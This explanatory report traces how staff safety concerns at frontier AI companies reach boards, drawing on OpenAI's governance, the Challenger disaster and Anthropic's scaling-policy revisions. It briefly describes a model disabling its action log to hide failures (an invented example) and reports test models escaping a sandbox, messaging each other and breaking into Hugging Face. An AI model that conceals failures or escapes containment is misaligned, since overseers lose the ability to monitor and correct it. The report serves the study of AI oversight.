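# How safety concerns travel inside frontier AI companies to their boards

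## How a safety concern is supposed to get from staff to the board

Frontier AI companies, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI division of SpaceX, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their researchers and engineers train the models, test them for dangerous abilities and watch how they behave once people use them, so staff are often the first to see that something is wrong. But staff seldom have the power to do much about it. Executives and, above them, the board of directors have that power, and a tester's concern usually has to pass through several layers of management before it reaches a director.

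### What a board does and what it can see

A board is the small group of directors who are legally responsible for a company. They appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions, such as a merger, and can order executives to stop a project. Management runs the company from day to day. Some directors are executives themselves. Independent directors are neither executives nor otherwise dependent on management, and they matter most when executives have a personal interest in the decision. Committees of a few directors each do much of the detailed work and report to the full board.

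Most directors are part-time. They typically meet a handful of times a year, read papers that management has written and listen to people whom management has chosen. They can also question staff, hire advisers or commission an investigation, but first they have to know that there is something to ask about. A financial statement would not show that a team had cut a safety test short. The evidence would be in test logs and records of model behaviour, which take technical skill and system access to read. A company may also finish and release a model between two scheduled meetings. Directors therefore supervise executives largely with information that those executives supply. This is true even in honest companies, because no board could read everything that thousands of employees write.

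### Five stages, and how a concern fails at each

A safety concern is a staff member's reasoned belief, which may be mistaken, that a model, test, release or practice could cause serious harm. Dissent, which takes more nerve, is a concern that someone voices against a decision or view leadership already holds. For example, a tester who reports an odd result has raised a concern. If the chief executive then approves the release and the tester objects, the objection is dissent.

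A safety concern must pass through five stages to have any effect at board level. Someone must notice the problem, then voice it to a person who can act on it or pass it on. Managers must forward it. Directors must receive it in substance, meaning they understand what might happen, how likely the staff think it is and what the staff want done. Then somebody must answer it with a decision. The process can fail at any of these stages.

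In an invented example, a company plans to release a model in nine days. In 3 of 400 test runs, the model switched off the tool that records its actions, each time just after failing at its task. The concern fails at the first stage if the tester blames the three gaps on faulty software, which causes most such gaps. Even if she suspects that the model was hiding its failures, she may keep quiet because the release date is fixed and her last warning had no effect. If she does write to her manager asking for a two-week delay, the manager has to fit her memo and thirty others onto one page for the executives, where it becomes "minor logging gaps, under investigation". The directors' papers report the finding on slide 41 as "Logging reliability 99.25%".

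The figure is correct, since 397 of the 400 runs left a complete record, and an executive could later say truthfully that the board was told. But no director has learned that the model may conceal its failures, or that the person who tested it wanted to wait. Even directors who understand this can still fail at the last stage, by asking for a fuller paper next quarter while the release goes ahead on schedule.

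No one in this example has to lie, because at each step someone simply shortened a message, which is a large part of a manager's job. Most concerns should never reach a board. If the manager had looked into the three runs, found a faulty disk and told the tester, the concern would have been answered without involving the board. A board that hears the whole case and releases the model anyway has also answered the concern, though perhaps wrongly. It is therefore hard to judge a company by how many concerns reach its board, since the number may be low because managers resolve problems or because they hide them.

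### The formal route at OpenAI

OpenAI has two boards, one for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the business that builds and sells the models. The Foundation controls the business. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.) This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in return for commitments. Nearly all the directors sit on both boards, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two bank chiefs whom the Foundation announced as directors in 2026.

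An employee with a concern normally starts with a manager. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, lists escalation by employees, automated monitoring and user complaints among the ways of detecting a safety incident. An internal response plan then sets out how staff rate the incident and which teams are told. Under OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers the most severe risks, any employee can also report a suspected breach of the framework through a separate policy on raising concerns. Employees can also ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the internal safety advice on it, within limits for highly sensitive information. This would help the tester in the example by letting her see some of what was passed to more senior staff.

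The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, provides the advice. Before each release that the *Preparedness Framework* covers, the group reviews the evidence on the model's capabilities and safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose better ones. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, so an employee who convinces the group may still not change the outcome. The chief executive also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms and are not named in the framework. The chief executive may reject the group's recommendations or decide without it, and the framework states that the group cannot "filibuster".

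The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. It is a committee of the Foundation's board and oversees safety across all of OpenAI. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, votes on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board. Fortune (2025) reported that the two attorneys general made his oversight a key part of their agreements with OpenAI. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee, and he is also a non-voting observer at the company. Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He and Kolter are the only committee members named in the announcement.

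Christiano's arrival matters at the fourth stage because a director with his background can read a technical finding without an executive to interpret it. He also has his own safety concern. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

The committee has strong formal powers. It can review executives' decisions and require reports from them, and OpenAI (2025) described an authority to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. Under the agreements of October 2025, the committee can also demand safeguards or halt a release. The full board can reverse an executive's decision. There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and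 its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring at two advocacy groups, quotes this testimony. It is not public whether a staff concern prompted either request for a delay.

The same report lists weaknesses in the committee's oversight. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and the report found no public sign that anyone on the Foundation's staff works on overseeing the company. OpenAI has not disclosed what counts as a "safety and security" matter, so outsiders cannot tell how far the committee's approval right reaches. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A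 team at OpenAI had seen the models exchanging messages as early as May but had not understood what this meant. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. The report comes from campaigners with a case to make, but OpenAI could answer the question in a short statement.

The committee was originally much closer to management. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, its leaders were Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* reported that its members also included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of the teams for alignment science, preparedness, safety systems and security. A concern about one of those teams would have gone to a committee that included the team's head. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board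 committee led by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members, according to Peters's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. The executives gave up their seats, but company leadership would still brief the committee.

The Mission Advisory Council's role is less clear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the council, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee in October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety staff. They described all three bodies as responsible for overseeing safety. Neither framework gives the council a part in release decisions, and its membership is unclear. Nothing public connects it with the mission alignment team, whose seven members OpenAI moved to other teams early in 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its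 mission alignment team*. According to the letter, which gives one side of a dispute, Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring directly with board members and senior executives, a shorter route to the board that no framework describes.

Other parts of the route also changed during 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from new models, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. In August the company began to rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* after its Astra model came close to the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The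 framework's April 2025 text predates the two-board structure and does not describe it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, keeps a role for both main bodies. Staff "may" review safety determinations with the Safety Advisory Group, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them. Read literally, that is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every release in scope.

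### The route at other companies

At Anthropic, a concern about a dangerous model would normally go through managers to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's policy on such risks, and then to the chief executive and the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial stake in the company, chooses some of the directors. There is no public record of how many staff concerns have reached those directors, or in what form.

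Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Alphabet's directors hold the real power over it. A safety concern would go first to Google DeepMind's internal safety councils and leadership, then through Alphabet's senior management to the board, most likely through the committee that handles audit and compliance. This route is longer than at a company that only does AI, and Alphabet's directors are also responsible for a search engine and an advertising business. Outsiders cannot see which findings about models reach the board.

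At Meta, a researcher would take a safety concern to the executives who run its AI work, and the concern would most naturally reach the board through the committee that oversees audit and risk. Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most shareholder votes, so he would lead the board that heard a concern about one of his own decisions. Little is public about what directors hear before Meta releases a model.

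SpaceX took over xAI, Musk's AI company, in early 2026, so a concern about xAI's models would now end with SpaceX's board, which also oversees a rocket business and a satellite network. Musk heads the combined company. Little is known about who below him would forward such a concern or which directors would take it up.

### Why most of the evidence concerns OpenAI

Far more is known about OpenAI than about any of these companies, for reasons that have little to do with how well concerns travel there. Directors testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. The restructuring produced written agreements with two states that set out what the safety committee may do. OpenAI published its own technical report after the Hugging Face attack. Staff have also leaked internal Slack messages, which Lovely (2026) used in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* to describe the company's politics.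 Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems in 2026. Much less is known, though, about what those companies' directors heard.

The number of published cases depends on how many lost concerns become public as well as on how many a company loses. Suppose that one company loses ten concerns in a year and lawsuits and leaks reveal five, while a second company loses twenty and only one becomes public. Judged by published cases, the second company would look better even though it lost twice as many concerns. The evidence from OpenAI can show how a concern gets lost, and it allows a cautious comparison of OpenAI in 2024 with OpenAI in 2026. It does not support the conclusion that a tester at Google or SpaceX would fare better.

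The OpenAI record has its own bias, because lawsuits and leaks come from disputes. A concern that a manager took seriously and a committee settled quickly leaves hardly any trace. Even the two delays Kolter described became public only because he testified in a lawsuit.

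## How risky practices come to seem normal

A concern fails at the first stage when the people who see a problem do not consider it dangerous. In the invented example, this happens if the tester attributes the three gaps in the log to faulty software. Suppose the next four models leave similar gaps and the company releases all four without any harm. Testers will then expect a few gaps in every model's log, and they will tell a new colleague who asks about them that they are normal. By then nobody has a concern to report, so the board would not hear about the gaps even if it had an excellent reporting system.

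The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People depart from a safety standard, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually accept the departure. "Deviance" covers a machine that performs outside its design limits as well as a person who skips a procedure, and it does not imply bad intentions. Vaughan's book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015), first appeared in 1996.

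### Challenger and the O-rings

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked from the right-hand booster rocket. The boosters were built in segments, and a rubber O-ring sealed each joint, with a second O-ring behind it as a backup.

NASA had known for years that the gas was eating into the seals. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion of the primary O-rings on 14 of the 24 earlier missions, including nine of the last ten. Some of the backup rings had eroded too.

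NASA came to accept this damage in small steps. When the erosion first appeared, engineers ran tests, thought they understood the cause and saw the next flights go well, as Vaughan recounts in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*. When the erosion came back, they tried fixes, including a heat-resistant putty that Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes. The shuttle kept returning safely, so the fixes seemed to work. Even when the erosion got worse, the backup ring held, which seemed to show that the joint had a margin of safety.

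NASA classed the O-rings as "Criticality 1", its category for parts whose failure would probably destroy the shuttle or kill the crew. That made the problem a formal constraint on launching, but NASA kept waiving the constraint because earlier flights had succeeded. Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, even suggested that NASA treat the matter as closed, though Thiokol did not expect to solve it soon. After the disaster, one of the managers responsible for the boosters explained that the erosion "was accepted and indeed expected", so it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight. The manager thought the January launch carried essentially the same risk as earlier ones, but was comparing it with flights on which the seals had also eroded rather than with the original design.

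Past success is some evidence of safety, but 24 successful flights are weaker evidence than they seem. If every flight had carried a 5% risk of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 29% chance of completing 24 in a row. The earlier flights were also a poor guide to the risk in cold weather, because none had launched in temperatures near freezing.

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about −1 °C. The evening before, Thiokol's engineers argued against the launch in a teleconference with NASA because they feared the cold would stop the O-rings from sealing the joints. They had too few test results to know how the rings behaved below 12 °C. NASA's managers, who had already faced several delays, asked for evidence to support the engineers' fears. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

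*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how NASA reversed the burden of proof for launches. The agency had once required evidence that a launch was safe, but by 1986 anyone who wanted a delay had to show that launching was unsafe. The lack of adequate data below 12 °C would have kept Challenger on the ground under the older rule, but NASA launched it under the newer one.

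### The amoral-calculator explanation

In the "amoral calculator" model of organisational failure, decision-makers weigh what they would gain by breaking a safety rule against what they could lose, and break it when the gain is larger. According to Psych Safety, the presidential commission on the Challenger disaster and the press had settled on a story of this kind, in which NASA's managers knew the launch was dangerous and went ahead anyway to keep to the schedule.

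Vaughan found from the records that nobody had broken a rule. The waivers were official, and Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* likewise describes an organisation that followed every prescribed procedure. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. People at NASA had analysed the damage, and that analysis and the flights that followed had convinced them that it was safe to fly.

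How far she is right depends partly on what the engineers could prove that evening. The business newsletter SmartBrief describes Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, as presenting hard evidence that the O-rings would fail, which would make the managers' decision very hard to excuse. Columbia Magazine and Sedlar and colleagues both describe engineers who were seriously worried but had too little data to support their concern. The second account fits better with the lack of tests below 12 °C.

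The two explanations call for different remedies. A larger fine should deter an amoral calculator, who weighs the penalty against the gain, but it will do little to people who believe they are following the rules. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule also has a reason to hide it, whereas people openly document and approve a normalised practice. A director who opened NASA's file on the O-rings would have found an acknowledged problem and a waiver for it, and could easily have taken this for good management.

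Both explanations can be partly true. A manager under pressure to launch may never consciously weigh lives against a schedule, but still ask for far more evidence from someone with bad news than from someone with good news.

### How a practice becomes legitimate

A practice that seems normal inside a company must also satisfy customers, regulators and investors. Legitimation is the process by which a practice, decision or person comes to seem proper to people both inside and outside the company. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. When a structure conflicts with the work, an organisation may keep the structure and do the work separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. For example, a company's safety committee might meet every month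 while a product team sets release dates without consulting it. This can last for years, because outsiders can check that a committee exists much more easily than they can find out what it has changed.

NASA's waivers failed in a different way. The waiver procedure was part of the work of launching a shuttle, and it turned each new level of damage into an approved one. A company that can show it followed its safety process exactly has therefore shown that the process wasn't decoupled from its work, but it may still have normalised greater risks. Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee twice formally requested a delay. His testimony is evidence against decoupling there, but it doesn't show whether the committee's idea of acceptable risk has shifted.

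Mark Suchman (1995) distinguished pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy, and all three can support a single practice, such as releasing a model that only the company's own staff have tested. Customers accept it for pragmatic reasons, because they get a better product sooner. Executives may defend it on moral grounds by arguing that a careful company has to stay ahead of careless ones. It has cognitive legitimacy if people take it for granted because every competitor does the same and new staff have never seen anything else. Cognitive legitimacy is the most harmful at the first stage. Staff can dispute a claim that a practice is useful or right, but they are unlikely to report the practice as dangerous if they see it as the normal way to release models. AI companies are especially exposed to this because they have few older standards and, as Barkett and colleagues point out, industry practice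 becomes the baseline.

Howard Becker's labelling theory, set out in *Outsiders* (1963), helps explain what happens to someone who does object. Becker argued that deviance depends on whether other people apply a rule to an act and treat somebody as a rule-breaker, not on the act itself. A "secret deviant" breaks a rule without anyone reacting, while a "falsely accused" person is treated as a rule-breaker without having broken a rule. The eroded O-rings violated the design standard but, after enough waivers, provoked little reaction. On the eve of the launch, the engineers who asked NASA to respect the limits of its data had to justify themselves.

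A tester who still worries about log gaps when everyone else has stopped may likewise seem fussy or disloyal, which makes the next tester less likely to speak. When a company dismisses safety staff, as OpenAI did in October 2026, Becker's approach would be to ask whether colleagues who did the same things kept their jobs. But objectors are sometimes wrong or really are difficult, and colleagues' reactions to a warning don't show whether the model is safe.

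### The case that AI companies are drifting

Barkett and colleagues compared Challenger with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them exceptionally well. They took four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational failure, traced them through the disasters, and then looked for them at frontier AI companies.

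Production pressure makes safety work seem like an obstacle. At AI companies, this pressure comes from competition for customers and the rivalry between the United States and China, so a test that might delay a release threatens the company's position. Prior success creates false assurance when a model passes its tests and goes on sale, no disaster follows, and the company treats this as proof that both the model and the tests were sound. The company then judges the next, more capable model against that record.

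The third mechanism is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way an organisation's structure hides information without anyone concealing it. At Three Mile Island, operators had got used to handling small faults without reports or analysis, so information about them never reached people with the authority and knowledge to act. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies define, run and enforce the safety evaluations meant to constrain them. Similarly, Boeing's employees did much of the certification work that the regulator was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies face all four mechanisms at once, with far less experience than NASA or Boeing had.

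The paper is better on how disasters happen than on what AI companies do. It asserts that the burden of proof has shifted at these companies just as it did at NASA, but three of the four works it cites for this date from 2018 or earlier, years before ChatGPT. It contains no interviews with staff and no count of releases that a safety team tried to delay. The paper describes its contribution as conceptual and accepts that resignations by safety researchers and repeated changes to safety policies would also be expected if the companies were learning.

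They also cite OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The attack shows that test models can escape and do damage, but it is a less clear case of normalisation. The team that saw the models' messages in May missed a warning, whereas normalisation means seeing the same warning many times and getting used to it.

The authors admit other limits. An engineer can measure the erosion of an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd response is an anomaly. The paper also treats companies and governments as if they drift for the same reasons. Most seriously, the full evidence for normalisation exists only after the failure, when investigators can see which of many small decisions mattered.

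### How good the evidence is

The review by Sedlar and colleagues is the broadest survey of research on normalisation of deviance. They searched four databases in February 2021, found 147 papers and kept 33 on high-risk industries such as healthcare, oil and gas, rail and aviation. They left out papers that discussed only the space shuttle disasters. The first author coded passages from each paper, and the team grouped the codes into seven factors: people getting used to risk, production pressure, poorly designed procedures, leadership, culture, a lack of bad consequences, and how an organisation responds to early warnings.

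Many of the examples are mundane. Some clinicians disconnected monitors before a patient had fully woken from anaesthesia, to get the operating room ready for the next patient. Train drivers on some routes met warning signals so often that they drove in a constant state of alarm and stopped giving the signals much weight. Several papers found that a new safety device could encourage shortcuts, because staff treated it as a solution when it was only a backup. AI companies could make the same mistake with a new monitoring tool.

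The factors appeared in all the main industry groups, but unevenly. Getting used to risk featured in eight of nine papers on process industries, such as chemicals and oil, but in only three of fourteen on healthcare. Barkett and colleagues overstate the review when they cite it as consistent evidence from every sector and suggest that these dynamics occur in any organisation that manages risk under competitive pressure. The reviewers searched for papers that used the term "normalization of deviance" or a similar one, so the papers they found were likely to describe normalisation. Of the 33 papers, 21 relied on secondary data, and many were conceptual. The reviewers describe their model as preliminary and untested.

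The disaster cases have a similar problem, because researchers chose them knowing how they ended. Some rules are too strict or badly designed, so many organisations that relax a rule turn out to be right, and no commission investigates those cases. Without those cases, researchers cannot tell how often normalisation leads to disaster. Barkett and colleagues accept this and claim only that their cases show how the process works.

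In *System Effects*, Vaughan herself raises the related problem of hindsight. She points out that the shuttle was still experimental and had anomalies on many parts on every mission, so O-ring erosion did not look like the danger signal it later seemed. The disaster looks predictable to anyone who now reads the O-ring file on its own, but NASA's engineers were working through many other problems at the time, and testers of AI models are in much the same position.

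Some signs of normalisation are visible before an accident. Sedlar and colleagues describe a 2013 study of NASA's records by Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley, who found that reports of anomalies declined as missions accumulated, both before the loss of the shuttle Challenger and before the loss of Columbia in 2003. The researchers thought that engineers had probably got used to the anomalies rather than fixed them. An AI company or its board could check the company's records for the same pattern.

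Another objection is that staff at AI companies know this literature. Many work full-time on safety, and their employers talk about catastrophic risk in public, which NASA and Boeing did not do at a comparable stage. Awareness probably helps, but NASA's history is discouraging. A piece of insulating foam caused Columbia to break up seven years after Vaughan's book and seventeen years after Challenger. Foam had come loose on at least 30 earlier missions, and NASA had downgraded the problem only months before the accident.

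Anthropic is a current example of a company that can describe a danger accurately and go on adding to it. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported an outside analysis that found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei's appeal was to the whole industry, so Anthropic does not contradict it by continuing to race while others do.

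### Testing a policy revision

Barkett and colleagues propose comparing successive versions of a company's safety policy to tell, before a disaster happens, whether the company is learning or normalising risk. If it is learning, changes should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If it is normalising risk, changes should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to competition should become more entrenched.

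Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good candidate because the company publishes each version with a log of changes. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would pause development.

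The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. It separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Strong protection against theft of a model by a state, for instance, is now an industry recommendation. In return, Anthropic promised to publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models. It kept its existing safeguards.

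Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had expected clear moments when a model crossed a threshold, but found a "zone of ambiguity" instead. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards needed for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The main argument in the policy itself is that if one developer paused while its competitors went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

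Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The article also reported that Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

On the proposed test, this looks more like normalisation than learning. The commitment became weaker, and the company explained the change largely by pointing to competitors. Williams and Freund show in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the provisions for competition had also been growing for years. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second version broadened this to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under the third, the company started from a lower level of safeguards and would add stronger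 ones if its rivals did or if it had a clear lead.

But the test leaves out what Anthropic's staff say they learned about the policy rather than the models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives a personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old rules, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop or slow development unilaterally. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He was defending his own work, but the disclosure does not flatter his employer. It also suggests that a strict rule can encourage normalisation, because it gives everyone a reason not to see what would trigger it.

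The test also counts every response to competitors as a bad sign, even one that should reduce risk. For example, the new policy commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost. The revision was also unlike the gradual, unnoticed drift at NASA, because executives proposed it, published their reasons and put it to a vote of the board. If they were wrong, they made a bad decision openly, which neither Vaughan's account nor the idea of the amoral calculator describes very well.

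The openness did not satisfy everyone. Karnofsky complains that many people regard any move towards a less binding policy as dishonourable, whatever its merits. In Becker's terms, he thinks critics have labelled the reviser the deviant. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They still worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. If that happened, Anthropic's exception could become normal practice across the industry.

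If Karnofsky is right about the old incentives, Anthropic should now find it easier to admit that it has reached a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic did so in November 2026, when it declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this judgement on what it expected from future models, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold.

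The admission fits Karnofsky's prediction, but there are other explanations. Five days earlier, the nonprofit evaluator METR had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to be frank with investors. The policy had also changed since February. Anthropic issued four more versions by July, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an update to the threshold for automated AI research. Anyone who applied the test to the whole series would have to find out what prompted each change, and whether the threshold Anthropic met in November was easier or harder to reach than the one it set in February.

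## How people are drawn into a company's core group

Newcomers pick up a group's beliefs, its loyalties and its limits on what anyone may say, mostly by watching colleagues and wanting to get on with them. Sociologists call this socialisation. For example, suppose a new tester asks about gaps in a model's log and hears that every model has them. The tester learns something about the log, but also that people on this team do not make a fuss about gaps. Socialisation happens in every workplace, and hospitals could hardly train surgeons without it.

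Newcomers learn whose opinion counts. A company's core group is the founders, executives and trusted researchers whose view of the company's purpose others adopt. Its members are not always the most senior people. The business writer Art Kleiner argued in *Who Really Matters* (2003) that employees act on what they think the core group wants, so its members can shape decisions they never discuss.

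Someone who has joined the core group, or hopes to, may see a danger clearly and still feel that a good colleague would not press the point. This differs from normalisation, which stops people from seeing the danger.

### Other reasons why colleagues agree

Suppose that 80 of a company's 100 researchers believe it must build powerful AI before its rivals do. Many may have believed this when they applied, and the company may have selected them for it without changing their minds. Others may have been honestly persuaded after hearing the arguments and checking them. They could say what evidence would change their minds, and they would probably keep the belief if they moved to a rival. A socialised belief depends more on the company, so researchers who held one would tend to pick up a new employer's version if they moved.

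An organisation indoctrinates people when it deliberately teaches them a doctrine, restricts their access to other views and punishes doubt. The psychologist Edgar Schein studied an extreme form in *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), about Americans imprisoned by the Chinese authorities, and stressed that the prisoners could not leave. AI researchers can read their employer's critics and find another job, so "indoctrination" rarely describes their situation.

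A company could partly distinguish selection from persuasion and socialisation by asking new staff about a belief on their first day and again a year later. If 80% held it both times, selection would explain most of the agreement. A rise from 30% to 80% would point to persuasion or socialisation. No frontier AI company appears to have published such a survey, so claims about how its culture affects staff rest on research from elsewhere and on what staff say.

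### How groups bring people in

*Toward a Theory of Organizational Socialization* (1979), by John Van Maanen and Schein, sets out the standard theory. It describes three ways people move through an organisation: into a different kind of work, up the hierarchy, or inwards, from the edge of a group towards its centre. People who move inwards hear things that outsiders do not, but only after colleagues have decided to trust them. A researcher who wants to know what executives are really planning therefore has a reason to seem dependable, and objecting often may not help them do so.

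Van Maanen and Schein also thought that newcomers trained by experienced members tend to carry on the job as they found it, while people with no predecessor have to work out their own way of doing it. Their chapter is theoretical but draws on fieldwork, including Van Maanen's time among police recruits. Gareth Jones (1986) later surveyed business graduates in their first jobs and found that those with more structured inductions were less inclined to change their roles. This supports their view, but it relies on the graduates' own reports and concerns ordinary jobs.

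Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand's *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations* (2003) describes three routes by which decent people come to take part in wrongdoing. In co-optation, rewards change how someone sees a practice. For example, a researcher whose standing depends on fast releases starts to find the case for them stronger. In the incremental route, people take small steps. A tester agrees to drop one minor test, then a larger one, and cannot easily object to the fifth without admitting that the first four were wrong. In compromise, people give way on one thing to protect another. A safety lead might accept a rushed release in return for more computing power for safety research, and owe the product team another favour next time.

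Ashforth and Anand based their account on published cases of corruption and did not test it themselves. Most of what AI companies do is legal, and many staff consider it admirable, so the comparison applies only to how commitment grows and does not imply that what people commit to is wrong.

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis argued that once a close-knit group has formed, its members can come to value agreement above a realistic look at their options. They keep doubts to themselves, and each takes the others' silence for consent. Some act as "mindguards", shielding the leader and the group from unwelcome information. Before the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the presidential adviser Arthur Schlesinger wrote against the plan. Robert Kennedy took him aside at a party and told him that the president had made up his mind and that he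 should not push the matter further.

Janis based his theory of groupthink on records and memoirs of a few decisions whose outcomes he already knew. Experiments have given the theory mixed support. Matie Flowers (1977) found that groups with domineering leaders shared fewer facts and proposed fewer solutions, but cohesion, which Janis considered central, made no measurable difference. Roderick Kramer (1998) reexamined the Bay of Pigs decision using newly released records and concluded that Kennedy's political calculations explained more than groupthink did. Mindguards clearly exist, but the evidence that friendship among leaders causes bad decisions is weak.

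Ambition can have much the same effect as friendship. For *Moral Mazes* (1988), the sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed 143 managers at several American companies and found that loyalty to one's boss mattered more than almost anything else. One manager's rules included never going around the boss, and telling him what he wanted to hear even when he asked for dissent. A manager who follows such rules will cut a tester's warning from the summary without being told to. Jackall's evidence is richer than Janis's because he talked to people whose careers were still under way. But he studied large, slow bureaucracies in the 1980s, where an unhappy manager had fewer other jobs to choose from than an AI researcher has now.

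### The argument that rivals are worse

Frontier AI companies share a belief that can turn loyalty to the company into something like a moral duty. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Somebody will build extremely powerful AI soon, whatever our company does.
2. The company in front will have the most influence over how safely that happens.
3. Our company would use this influence better than the rival that would replace us.
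4. If we slow down, we will lose our place.
5. The good we can do in front outweighs the danger we add by racing.

Therefore our company must stay in front.

Karen Hao describes an early version of this pattern in *Empire of AI* (2025). She reports that in about 2019 Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but hold back their release, partly to gain lead time over others. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto describes the pattern since then as a kind of pantomime, in which people founded xAI to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind.

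If staff at five companies each believe that their own company is the most responsible, the staff of at least four are wrong. This should worry anyone who holds the belief, since people at the other four are presumably just as sure. But the argument can still hold, because a company only has to be better than whichever rival would take its place, and the second most careful of the five is better than three of its rivals.

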